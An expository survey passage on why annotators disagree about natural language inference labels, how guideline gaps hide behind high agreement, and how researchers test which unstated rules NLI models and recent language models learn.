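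Jiang and de Marneffe studied why people disagree about NLI. They took a random sample of 450 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 labels, and sorted them by the likely reason for disagreement. One of them developed the categories on the first 400 pairs. Two people then independently categorised the other 50, along with 60 MNLI pairs on which no label had a majority. They needed no new categories, and their agreement was 0.69 on a measure similar to kappa.

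The table gives the number of pairs in each category. The numbers add up to more than 450 because a pair can belong to several categories.

| Class | Category | What annotators have to decide | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentence meaning | Lexical | Do "technological advances" include advances in electronics? | 124 |
| Uncertain sentence meaning | Implicature | Does "some of the most authentic" papyrus mean "not all"? | 24 |
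| Uncertain sentence meaning | Presupposition | Does "What changed?" contradict "Nothing changed"? | 12 |
| Uncertain sentence meaning | Probabilistic enrichment | Does Sir James's nod mean that he agrees? | 165 |
| Uncertain sentence meaning | Imperfection | What does "profit rather" mean? | 22 |
| Underspecified guidelines | Coreference | Do both sentences describe the same people or event? | 75 |
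| Underspecified guidelines | Temporal reference | At what time must the hypothesis be true? | 12 |
| Underspecified guidelines | Interrogative hypothesis | Can one question entail another? | 15 |
| Annotator behaviour | Accommodating minimally added content | Does it matter that the hypothesis adds "said the report"? | 51 |
| Annotator behaviour | High overlap | Does a hypothesis follow because it repeats the premise's words? | 8 |

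Coreference affects 17% of the pairs. In one pair, one sentence describes vendors cramming the streets with shrine offerings, and the other describes vendors lining the streets with torches and fires. The sentences can describe the same event only if the vendors are the same people.

Temporal reference affects about 3%. In one premise, a park was named after Corbett after India became independent, and the hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett". The hypothesis is true if the park only needs to have had that name at some time. But "used to" suggests that the park has since changed its name, and the premise doesn't support that. The 100 votes split almost evenly, with 36 for entailment, 34 for neutral and 30 for contradiction.

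Hypotheses that are questions make up another 3%. "How did you get it?" and "How did you get your hands on this object?" mean nearly the same thing, but 45 annotators chose entailment and 52 chose neutral.

Jiang and de Marneffe also list how often the categories occurred together. By those counts, at least one of the three guideline categories applied to 87 of the first 400 pairs (22%) and 31 of the 110 later ones (28%). Better guidelines could probably settle more disagreement than these shares suggest, because a rule about how likely a hypothesis has to be would also help with cases like Sir James's nod, which belong to the largest category.

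It is also hard to tell a slip from an unwritten convention. One premise states that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". Strictly, the addition doesn't follow, but 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. Someone who applied the strict definition would have to count all 97 labels as errors. When a hypothesis about "current history" added the word "American", 32 annotators accepted it, and only seven accepted the claim that windsurfing equipment is available for hire in Tel Aviv "all year round". A model trained on labels like those for the first pair will learn to ignore small additions, even if the definition rules them out.

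Similar splits can have different meanings. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that everyone may have roughly the same idea of how likely Sir James is to agree, and that the votes reflect this likelihood. But in the pair about restricting the timing of a product's release, a reader who thinks of the time after the release can be certain of entailment, while one who thinks of the time before it can only judge what is likely. Jiang and de Marneffe propose collecting written explanations, or ratings on a sliding scale, to find out which is happening.

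### Asking 50 or 100 people

If disagreement were just random error, collecting more labels would show them clustering around a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. Fifty crowd workers rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

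They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model used a single bell curve, as if there were one true answer plus error. The other could use several curves if the ratings formed separate groups. For most pairs, the extra curves didn't improve predictions of the ten ratings set aside. But for 20% of the pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and where the models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted better. In one such pair, annotators disagreed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

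Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also checked whether people disagreed only because they lacked context. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made hypotheses by replacing a word with a related one. Workers rated the two words alone, the two sentences, or the hypothesis against a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain part of the rise, but it doesn't easily explain why the ratings also formed separate groups more often with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

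ChaosNLI provides evidence from ordinary labels. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Workers had to label five easy examples correctly, then complete 10 to 12 training examples. About a tenth of their later work was hidden checks, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them.

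When 100 new annotators labelled each pair, the most popular label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Some disagreements nearly disappeared. Three of the original five annotators had accepted that a woman on a bench wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. The new annotators were still divided on other pairs, such as one whose premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and whose hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

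Nie and colleagues also wanted a human benchmark for the language models they were testing, so they collected another 100 labels from separate annotators for each of 200 random pairs from each dataset. They compared the two sets of votes with a measure that is 0 when the proportions are identical and can't exceed 1. The votes were similar, with an average difference of 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Assuming that the three labels were equally popular would have given differences of 0.38 and 0.30.

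### Unclear sentences and unclear questions

Reproducible splits rule out careless clicking as the main explanation, but they don't prove that people hold different opinions about the same question. Suppose the guidelines don't specify whether two sentences describe the same event, and half of all workers assume they do. Every new group of 100 workers will then split in about the same way.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's instructions may have contributed to some of the splits in their workers' ratings. They asked how likely it was that the second sentence in a pair "is also true, describes the same scenario, or expresses the same opinion". Two sentences can both be true but describe different scenarios, so one worker could rate a pair high and another rate it low without disagreeing about any fact. In one of the clearest splits, on an SNLI pair, people seemed to disagree about whether two descriptions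 could refer to the same scenario. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept the instructions light because they wanted to know what people infer without detailed guidance. Their results answer that question well, but they can't show how workers would have rated the pairs if the instructions had been clearer.

Asking annotators about each other's answers can reveal how many disagreements are real. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and could mark both answers as equally correct. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators recognised the other interpretation as valid but did not share it.

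Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that NLI systems should first detect ambiguity in the sentences and identify its type, then write out the possible readings and label each one separately. For example, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but both can be true if Mary is a celebrity whom he admires from a distance. They set aside disagreement caused by guidelines, because clearer instructions can usually resolve it and it doesn't reflect real differences in interpretation.

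Jayaweera and Dorr's proposal would preserve information that a single label loses. But they acknowledge that no established method separates ambiguous sentences from gaps in the guidelines, and one of their examples shows the difficulty. An organisation "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when a new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. They attribute the choice between entailment and neutral to ambiguous language. Yet two readers could agree that the sentence hints at a waiting list and disagree about whether a hint is enough for entailment, which only the guidelines can settle.

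The grammar of the sentences doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. Choi studied words such as "no", "most" and "only", which change the inferences that a sentence supports. If some dogs bark, then some animals bark, but if no dogs bark, it doesn't follow that no animals do. Such words might cause disagreement, because annotators who lose track of them could get the wrong answer.

Choi used a program to search all 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI for these words. Annotators disagreed slightly more about hypotheses that contained them, though the program's errors could account for most of the difference. The presence and type of these words explained less than 4% of the variation in disagreement between pairs. A larger set of 20 grammatical features explained about 5%. In the pairs that are also in VariErr, annotators gave a similar mix of reasons whether or not the hypothesis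 contained these words.

All the pairs in this study had already divided the original annotators, which limits how much variation there was to explain. The program also ignored questions and "if" clauses, both known to cause trouble. The study doesn't show how much of the other 95% comes from gaps, but it does suggest that a dataset maker who searches only for sentences with complicated logic will miss most of the disputed pairs.

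### How agreement can hide a gap

All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of the checked pairs in SNLI, and kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Bowman and colleagues called the overall rate of agreement "extremely high" and attributed some of the disagreement to the uncertainty of everyday inference.

Workers' agreement on contradictions depends heavily on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event. They took this assumption from the imaginary photo, not from an explicit rule, so these figures don't show that the definition of contradiction has the fewest gaps. Neutral would probably have the lowest kappa even with perfect instructions, because it lies between the other two labels.

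An invented example shows how far agreement can mislead. Two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 100 pairs of sentences from newspapers, and their instructions don't say whether to assume that the sentences in a pair describe the same event. Seventy pairs have obvious labels: 30 entailment, 20 neutral and 20 contradiction. The other 30 are like the pair about boats sinking in different oceans. Ana assumes that the sentences in each of these pairs describe the same event and labels all 30 contradiction, while Ben doesn't assume this and labels them neutral.

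Ana and Ben agree on 70 of the 100 pairs. Ana labelled 30 pairs as entailment, 20 as neutral and 50 as contradiction, while Ben labelled 30, 50 and 20. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.29, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.58. This score is mediocre, but the disagreement is useful because the 30 disputed pairs clearly have the same problem.

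Now suppose that Ben makes the same assumption as Ana. Both assign the three labels to 30, 20 and 50 pairs, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.38. They agree on every pair, so kappa is (1 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 1. The instructions still don't cover the 30 pairs, but there are no disputed pairs to read. If Ana and Ben had both treated the sinkings as separate events, kappa would also be 1, but 30 of the labels would be different. Two teams could follow the same instructions, report perfect agreement and publish datasets that conflict on 30% of the pairs.

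The shared assumption can hide the gap even if a few workers don't make it. If 95% of workers make it, five chosen at random will all agree on 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of pairs. Most of the remaining pairs will have a single dissenting vote, which looks like a careless mistake.

Jiang and de Marneffe found gaps that most annotators filled in the same way. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label for 11 of the 75 pairs with a coreference problem, 3 of the 12 with a problem about time and 3 of the 15 whose hypothesis was a question. Those pairs were in the sample only because the original five annotators had disagreed about them. Pairs on which the original annotators all agreed may well contain many more gaps, which nobody would have had a reason to look for.

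### Adding one clause and relabelling

If a gap caused a disagreement, a rule that fills the gap should end it. Dataset makers can test this in four steps:

1. Collect disputed items that seem to raise the same question, such as whether two sentences describe one event. Add some items that raise the question but caused no dispute, and some clear ones that it doesn't affect.
2. Write one clause that answers only this question, such as "Assume that both sentences describe the same event". With several new clauses, it would be hard to tell which one had worked.
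3. Recruit new annotators, and randomly give half of them the old instructions and half the new ones.
4. Compare the two groups' labels on each item.

The group with the old instructions is necessary because disputed items often show less disagreement when they are labelled again. The vote on the woman with headphones went from 3–2 to 93–7 without any new rule about headphones, so if a rule had been added between the two votes, it would have seemed to work.

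Suppose that annotators with the old instructions split evenly on the boat pairs, while nine out of ten with the new clause choose contradiction. The clause has then resolved most of the disagreement. Giving a third group the opposite clause, "Do not assume that both sentences describe the same event", could provide stronger evidence. If that group chooses neutral, the sentences allow both labels and the instructions determine which one people choose.

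Adding the opposite clause can also reveal a gap when annotators agree. If Ana and Ben both assume a single event, telling them to assume it changes no labels, but telling them not to changes 30. The added clause must be compatible with the original wording. Annotators would also change their labels if told to call every true sentence false, but that wouldn't reveal a gap.

If the split remains, an unclear clause is one possible cause. Mistakes on the clear items would point to carelessness. Otherwise, annotators' written reasons should help show whether they read the clause differently, lacked information or rejected the rule.

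Annotators may still differ in opinion when clearer guidelines lead them to choose the same label. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, people with detailed guidelines on hate speech agreed far more than people with a one-sentence definition, but they may have kept their own views about the posts. One check is to show annotators both labels afterwards, as in *ToxiREX*. Ben would probably say that "contradiction" is right if the sentences are about the same sinking. But somebody who labelled a joke as hateful only because the guidelines required it may still think the guidelines are wrong.

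Several projects have used simpler versions of this procedure. In the workflow from *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), the person who commissioned the work receives a collection of ambiguous examples and labels some of them. The software then adds the labelled examples to the instructions to show workers what to select and what not to. This takes little effort, but without a written clause, workers have to guess which feature of each example matters.

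*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules before the main annotation began. The paper argues that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements, because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of the items. This is weak evidence, since a gap in the guidelines usually divides annotators between two reasonable labels and seldom leads all five to choose different ones.

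*CLIP* (2021), which introduced a dataset of hospital discharge notes labelled with follow-up tasks for doctors, discussed each disagreement in a set of shared examples with its annotators. It determined whether someone had misapplied a guideline or the guidelines left the case open, and in open cases it added a rule or an example. Two of the annotators then revised all the existing labels to correct mistakes and match the new guidelines.

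## Testing what a model learned where the instructions were silent

Relabelling disputed items shows how people handle cases the instructions don't cover. A trained model also gives an answer in every such case, but its score on an ordinary test set doesn't reveal which rule it follows. To find out, researchers build test pairs from these cases and work out in advance which label each plausible rule would give.

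### Building the test

Rules A and B from the example of Jo's cat differ on questions. For "Did Jo's cat yawn?" and "Jo has a cat", Rule A gives entailment and Rule B gives neutral. A model that answers entailment might be following Rule A, but it might also have treated the question as a statement, or relied only on the fact that both sentences mention Jo and a cat. Control pairs, on which both rules agree, help to rule out these other explanations, because a wrong answer on one reveals a problem other than which rule the model learned.

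| Premise | Hypothesis | Rule A | Rule B | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | Jo has a cat. | entailment | neutral | (test pair) |
| Jo's cat yawned. | Jo has a cat. | entailment | entailment | The model doesn't understand the possessive. |
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | Jo's cat yawned. | neutral | neutral | The model treats questions as statements. |
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | Amy has a cat. | neutral | neutral | The model matches words and ignores who has the cat. |

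The pairs follow the design of IMPPRES, a test set of about 25,500 sentence pairs introduced in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020). A program filled in templates written by linguists, so it could easily produce many versions of each pair with different words. It also produced some strange sentences, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta".

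### Questions, commands and fragments

Gubelmann and colleagues argue that only a clear assertion can entail or contradict anything, and they tested whether models trained on MNLI follow that rule. They first read 1,000 randomly chosen MNLI premises and found 153 that weren't clear assertions. To collect more, they used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, which classified 1,875 premises from MNLI's training data as questions, commands or fragments. They checked 636 of these themselves and kept 406. Each premise came with the hypotheses that workers had written for it, normally one for each label, which gave 1,218 test pairs that are all neutral under the strict rule.

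Gubelmann and colleagues gave three language models already trained on MNLI some further training on ordinary MNLI pairs, then tested them. On average, the models chose neutral for 32% of the test pairs. The researchers call this random, since a model guessing among three labels would score about 33%.

A model that had learned the workers' labels perfectly would score about 33%, the same as one that guessed, because the workers' labels for these pairs were evenly split between entailment, contradiction and neutral. The test pairs came from the models' training data, so copying seems more likely than guessing. Comparing the models' answers with the workers' labels would show which they did, since a guessing model would match about a third of the labels and a copying model nearly all. In either case, the models weren't following the strict rule.

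Gubelmann and colleagues then retrained the models on 6,000 pairs, divided equally among the three labels. They varied the share of neutral pairs whose premise the parser had classified as a non-assertion. As this share rose from a third to 100%, scores on the test pairs rose too, and RoBERTa-large reached 89%. Accuracy on MNLI's own evaluation pairs fell from 86% to 77%.

Some of that fall is unavoidable, because a model that follows the strict rule must disagree with MNLI whenever a non-assertion is labelled entailment or contradiction. Gubelmann and colleagues estimate that such pairs make up 6.6% of the dataset, but they count only the non-assertions their parser can find. Two thirds of the 153 in 1,000 would be about 10%, enough to explain the whole fall.

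The retraining data may also explain the fall in accuracy. When all the neutral pairs had premises that the parser had classified as non-assertions, the training data included very few ordinary neutral pairs, such as one in which two dogs run through a field and the hypothesis adds that they are chasing a stick. A model could do well on this data by choosing neutral only when the premise looked odd, but it would then mislabel many ordinary neutral pairs in MNLI. Measuring accuracy separately on those pairs would show how much of the fall comes from this.

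It is also unclear whether the 89% reflects the principle or a surface cue. The same parser selected premises for both retraining and testing. Gubelmann and colleagues removed the parser's false alarms from the test but did not add non-assertions it had missed. In the sample of 1,000, it missed more than a third of the non-assertions. A model could therefore pass by learning the signs the parser uses, such as a missing subject.

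Punctuation alone probably can't explain the score, since only 23% of the non-assertions in the sample ended in a question mark or exclamation mark. But it is a simple example of a surface cue. Suppose a model answers neutral whenever the premise contains a question mark and otherwise follows Rule A. Three pairs would help distinguish this model from one that had learned the principle.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Only assertions count | A question mark means neutral |
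|---|---|---|---|
| Did Loral harm national security? | Something harmed national security. | neutral | neutral |
| How much? asked the northerner. | The northerner asked something. | entailment | neutral |
| when did loral harm national security | Loral harmed national security. | neutral | entailment |

The first pair is like those in the test and doesn't separate the two rules. The second has a premise that Gubelmann and colleagues give as an example of an assertion containing a question. The third lacks punctuation, like some questions in MNLI.

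Even people can't always identify an assertion from its form. *DRInQ* (2026), a study of what people imply by asking questions, points out that a question can serve to inform, warn or make a rhetorical comment. Somebody who asks "Who needs another meeting?" is usually claiming that nobody does. Annotators who applied the strict rule would still have to decide whether to treat this question as an assertion, because the rule doesn't cover it.

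### "Some", "not all" and Jo's cat

MNLI's instructions also don't specify whether implicatures and presuppositions count. To see whether the examples fill this gap, Jeretič and colleagues asked three experts in formal semantics and pragmatics to read 200 MNLI pairs. At least two experts agreed on only eight cases of presupposition and three of implicature. Only one of these 11 pairs was of a kind that IMPPRES tests, where a particular word or construction triggers the inference.

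Jeretič and colleagues then tested three models trained on MNLI: BERT, which was the strongest, an older neural network, and a "bag of words" model, which ignores word order. For each pair of words, such as "some" and "all" or "good" and "excellent", the test had one set of expected labels for a logical reader and another for a pragmatic reader, who takes "some" to imply "not all".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
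|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo didn't eat all of the cake. | neutral | entailment |
| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo ate all of the cake. | neutral | contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake. | Jo ate some of the cake. | entailment | contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake. | Jo ate none of the cake. | contradiction | contradiction |

The last pair is a control. BERT got almost all the controls right. The other two models were unreliable on them, so their answers to the test pairs are hard to interpret. Even BERT's answers made sense only for "some" and "all". It treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and also "or" and "and", so it couldn't have been applying either rule to those words.

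For "some" and "all", 55% of BERT's answers matched the pragmatic labels and 36% matched the logical ones. BERT's answers leaned towards the pragmatic reading, but not consistently. It gave more pragmatic answers when "some" was in the premise and fewer when a sentence contained a negation, so each percentage is an average over cases that BERT treated differently.

The presupposition results were more mixed. BERT always inferred that Jo has a cat from a sentence saying that Jo's cat went somewhere, but it almost never inferred that exactly two flowers bloomed from "both flowers that bloomed died". Jeretič and colleagues also tested whether presuppositions survived questions, negation and similar constructions, using only the cases where BERT had passed the relevant controls. It recognised at least 80% of the presuppositions in those cases, which fits Rule A. However, it did no better than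 chance when the hypothesis was about somebody else's cat, so its answers may have depended little on who owned the cat.

Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, examined this weakness more closely. They replaced the names in the premises, which should have made every altered pair neutral. For example, the premise might be that Alice's drawing stunned the audience, while the hypothesis was still about Rose's drawing. On the pairs with possessives, BERT's accuracy fell from 71% to 26%.

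Kabbara and Cheung also removed the possession itself, changing "Rose's drawing stunned the audience" to "Rose stunned the audience". Of the 707 pairs that BERT had labelled entailment, only four kept that label. Understanding could explain this, but so could word matching, because the change also removed the word "drawing" from the premise. Of the 941 pairs that BERT had labelled contradiction, 529 kept the label, although nothing in the new premises contradicted the hypotheses. They conclude that the models rely on surface cues, and the contradiction results are good evidence for this.

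IMPPRES also assumed that presuppositions always survive in questions and "if" clauses, without checking what people think. In *PROPRES*, Asami and Sugawara (2023) collected about nine labels from people for each of 900 of its pairs. For "Did all nine actors that left sleep?", 83% of answers treated it as settled that exactly nine actors had left. For "If Mary only testifies", only 62% treated it as settled that Mary testifies, so a model that rejects that presupposition isn't clearly wrong. On the questions, most people's answers were closer to Rule A than to Gubelmann and colleagues' strict rule. DeBERTa, another model trained on MNLI, accepted the presupposition about the nine actors only half the time, so it had not fully learned people's practice either.

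### Pretraining as a source of defaults

Jeretič and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains how BERT learned to read "some" as "not all" from a dataset with so few examples of that reading. In pretraining, before BERT sees any labelled examples, it learns to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. People wrote that text expecting readers to draw everyday inferences, so BERT may learn those inferences from patterns in the text. Training on MNLI could then lead it to accept them as valid.

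This argument works by elimination, but the experts' check doesn't fully rule out MNLI. If one in 200 of MNLI's roughly 433,000 pairs were relevant, the dataset would contain more than 2,000 relevant pairs. One pair is too few for a reliable estimate, but it shows that MNLI has some relevant pairs. At least one expert also marked 42 pairs in the sample as examples from which a model could learn something about pragmatic inference in general.

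The bag-of-words model's results raise a further doubt about the presupposition results. After the same filtering, it recognised at least 90% of the presuppositions in questions and similar constructions. It started with information about individual words, learned from other text, but none about how sentences work. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that word order matters little here, because "Jo's cat" presupposes that Jo has a cat wherever it appears in a sentence. If so, a model could often recognise presuppositions by matching words, which it could learn to do from MNLI.

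Word matching explains BERT's answers for "some" less well. The sentences "Jo ate some of the cake" and "Jo ate all of the cake" differ by one word, so a model that relied on overlap would choose entailment. The pragmatic answer is contradiction, and BERT gave pragmatic answers more often for this kind of pair than for the same two sentences in the reverse order. Pretraining remains a plausible source of that preference.

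Later models allow a more direct test, because some developers release versions from several stages of training. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared such versions on IMPPRES items, using the same four examples in every prompt. OLMo-3 chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 76% of the time after pretraining alone, and 40% of the time after training on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Tülu-3's rate fell from 46% to 14% after its developers trained it to prefer some answers over others. But Qwen2.5's rate rose from 41% to 86% after training on another model's reasoning.

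Pretraining can give a model a default reading of "some", and later training can strengthen or weaken it. The developers presumably weren't thinking about the word at any stage. The default varies between pretrained models, and the comparison doesn't identify what in the pretraining text produced it.

Such defaults also affect tasks that a model learns from a few examples in its prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples whose labels fitted two rules equally well. When one rule depended on sentiment and the other on a superficial feature such as punctuation, the models strongly preferred the sentiment rule.

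### One hundred training runs

If pretraining and the labels together determined which rule a model learns, training it again would give the same result. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same examples each time. Only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final classifying layer differed.

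On ordinary MNLI pairs, the runs' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, which tests whether a model chooses entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. One kind of pair swaps the subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

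The counting argument had shown only that models could disagree like this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the 100 models fell into two distinct groups. One group used sentence structure, and the other relied mainly on which words the sentence contained.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many different solutions that fit the data equally well, so small random differences determine which solution a run reaches. They suggest using models with stronger built-in biases, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence. Random differences don't affect everything, though. No run scored above 4% on pairs like the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" and the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". Pretraining and MNLI consistently led to the wrong answer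 on these passives, but didn't determine how a model would treat swapped subjects.

MNLI's instructions settle the case of swapped subjects, since nobody following them would think that the lawyer must have visited the doctor. The experiment shows that the examples can leave a rule open even when the instructions settle it. Where the instructions don't cover a case, the runs may differ even more, but that needs its own experiment. Gubelmann and colleagues averaged three runs per model without reporting how much the runs differed, and Jeretič and colleagues seem to have tested only one version of BERT.

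The repeated runs also show that models don't always adopt annotators' conventions. Nearly all annotators ignored the added "said the report" in the pair about empty hospital beds and chose entailment, but none of the 100 versions of BERT did.

Large language models vary between training runs too. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, found significant differences in both overall scores and individual predictions when only the random seed changed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same small Llama model, trained on the same data, could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Researchers who want to know what models learn from a dataset therefore have to train more than one on it.

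### The same cases in 2025 and 2026

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before answering, and users can often control how much of this "thinking" they do. Kou and colleagues varied the amount of thinking when they tested 40 open models and seven closed ones on IMPPRES items. They asked, for example, whether somebody who says "Some teenagers criticize Guy" believes that not all teenagers do. Thinking made 30 of the open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. GPT-5 gave the pragmatic answer for "some" about 21 percentage points less often with the most thinking than with the least.

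Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models' reasoning to ask for an immediate answer. Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading of "some", which is "some but not all", 36% of the time before it had written anything, 52% after about a hundred words of reasoning, and 1% at the end. It often began with the pragmatic reading and then rejected it. An assistant that reasons this way may take "some of the tests failed" to mean that all of them might have.

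A second version of the test was closer to NLI. Models had to say whether the second sentence must be true if the first is, must be false, or could be either. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the pragmatic answer at most 9% of the time, compared with 55% for BERT. The tests aren't equivalent, though. BERT had only MNLI's labels to go on, while "must be true" comes close to stating the strict definition, so the question itself largely settled what the instructions had left open.

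The wording of the question even affected the direction of the change. More thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more pragmatic when the question was about the speaker's beliefs, but less pragmatic in the three-way version. Much of the apparent increase was a growing tendency to say yes. In control tests, more thinking also led the model to answer "yes" more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, and to give fewer pragmatic answers when they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer.

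Thinking had the opposite effect on presuppositions, raising Qwen3-8B's agreement with IMPPRES's labels from 50% of items to 72%. Some of the remaining disagreements may be over cases where people also disagree, such as "If Mary only testifies".

Conditionals are still difficult to evaluate. *Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 struggled with presuppositions in "if" sentences. Models retrained on earlier presupposition datasets often got worse on the new sentences, which suggests that they had learned something narrower than a general principle. But a linguist assigned the labels with formal theories in mind, so a model can be marked wrong for answering as most people would, as with the scuba diver's wetsuit.

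In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided fixed labels by asking 120 people and four language models, including GPT-5, to rate how likely each presupposition was. The models whose ratings were closest to people's often gave poor explanations, while those with better explanations gave less human-like ratings, so a model that gives the same answers as people may not reason as they do. The contrast may be less sharp than it appears, because the explanations were judged against a checklist by another language model, which agreed with human judges on 79% of the points checked.

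There is less evidence about questions and commands. In December 2022, Gubelmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 96 pairs. The parser had classified each premise as a non-assertion, and workers had written each hypothesis as an entailment. ChatGPT accepted the entailment in 54% of the pairs, and did better on incomplete fragments than on questions and commands. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that both a system built on a language model and a separate NLI model often treated accusations as facts. The NLI model could also treat an expected event as if it had already happened.

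These errors are related to the Loral example but aren't the same. "The senator accused Loral of harming national security" is an assertion, and it clearly doesn't establish that the accusation is true. Testing how a current model handles the question "Did Loral harm national security?" would require instructions as open as MNLI's. If the prompt asks what "must be true", a neutral answer might show only that the model followed the prompt.

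## Working out the task from a finished dataset

Users of a finished dataset usually can't ask its annotators how they handled cases that the guidelines left open. These users have the labels and any published definition of the task, and the two may not match. One way to work out the task that the labels imply is to write several exact definitions, find cases where those definitions require different labels, and check which definition fits the dataset's labels or the answers of a model trained on them.

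### Three readings of the NLI labels

Blanck and colleagues used this approach on SNLI, comparing three readings of its labels. The table gives each reading for a premise a and a hypothesis b. The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", □ means "in every possible situation", and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation". On each reading, a pair is neutral if it is neither entailment nor contradiction.

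| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | a → b | a → ¬b |
| Strict | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) |
| Possible-premise | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) |

Under the plain reading, no pair can be neutral. In elementary logic, an if–then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Suppose that two dogs in a photo are running through a field. If they are chasing a stick, "if the dogs are running, they are chasing a stick" is true, so the pair is entailment. If they aren't, "if the dogs are running, they are not chasing a stick" is true, so the pair is contradiction. If no dogs are running, both if–then statements are true and the pair gets both labels. Yet SNLI's workers wrote a neutral sentence for every caption. Blanck and colleagues found two earlier papers that had defined entailment and contradiction this way and overlooked the problem.

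The strict reading is the possible-worlds definition. Under it, the pair is neutral because the running dogs are chasing a stick in some possible situations but not in others. Blanck and colleagues don't specify which situations are possible, but they suggest counting only those similar enough to the real world, because SNLI's instructions let workers use their knowledge of the world.

On the strict reading, an impossible premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, because no possible situation makes the premise true. A dataset with one gold label per pair can't record both labels. On the possible-premise reading, any pair with an impossible premise is neutral, so every pair has exactly one label.

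Photo captions favour the possible-premise reading, since an accurate caption always describes a possible situation. Blanck and colleagues cite a check that found no self-contradictory premises in 1,000 pairs from a later version of SNLI. But captions alone can't show which of the two readings is meant, so the researchers needed premises that were not originally captions.

### Swapping the premise and the hypothesis

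They got such premises by swapping the two sentences in a pair. On the strict reading, if a contradicts b, then b must contradict a, because "a contradicts b" means that no possible situation makes both sentences true, whatever their order. In symbols, □(a → ¬b) and □(b → ¬a) are both equivalent to □¬(a ∧ b). The possible-premise reading also requires the premise to be possible, so after the swap, b contradicts a only if b is possible.

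| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict reading | Possible-premise reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | contradiction |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Two dogs are running through a field. | contradiction | contradiction |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The dogs are wide awake and fast asleep. | contradiction | contradiction |
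| The dogs are wide awake and fast asleep. | Two dogs are running through a field. | contradiction and entailment | neutral |

Only the last pair separates the two readings. Dogs can't be wide awake and fast asleep at once, so its premise is impossible.

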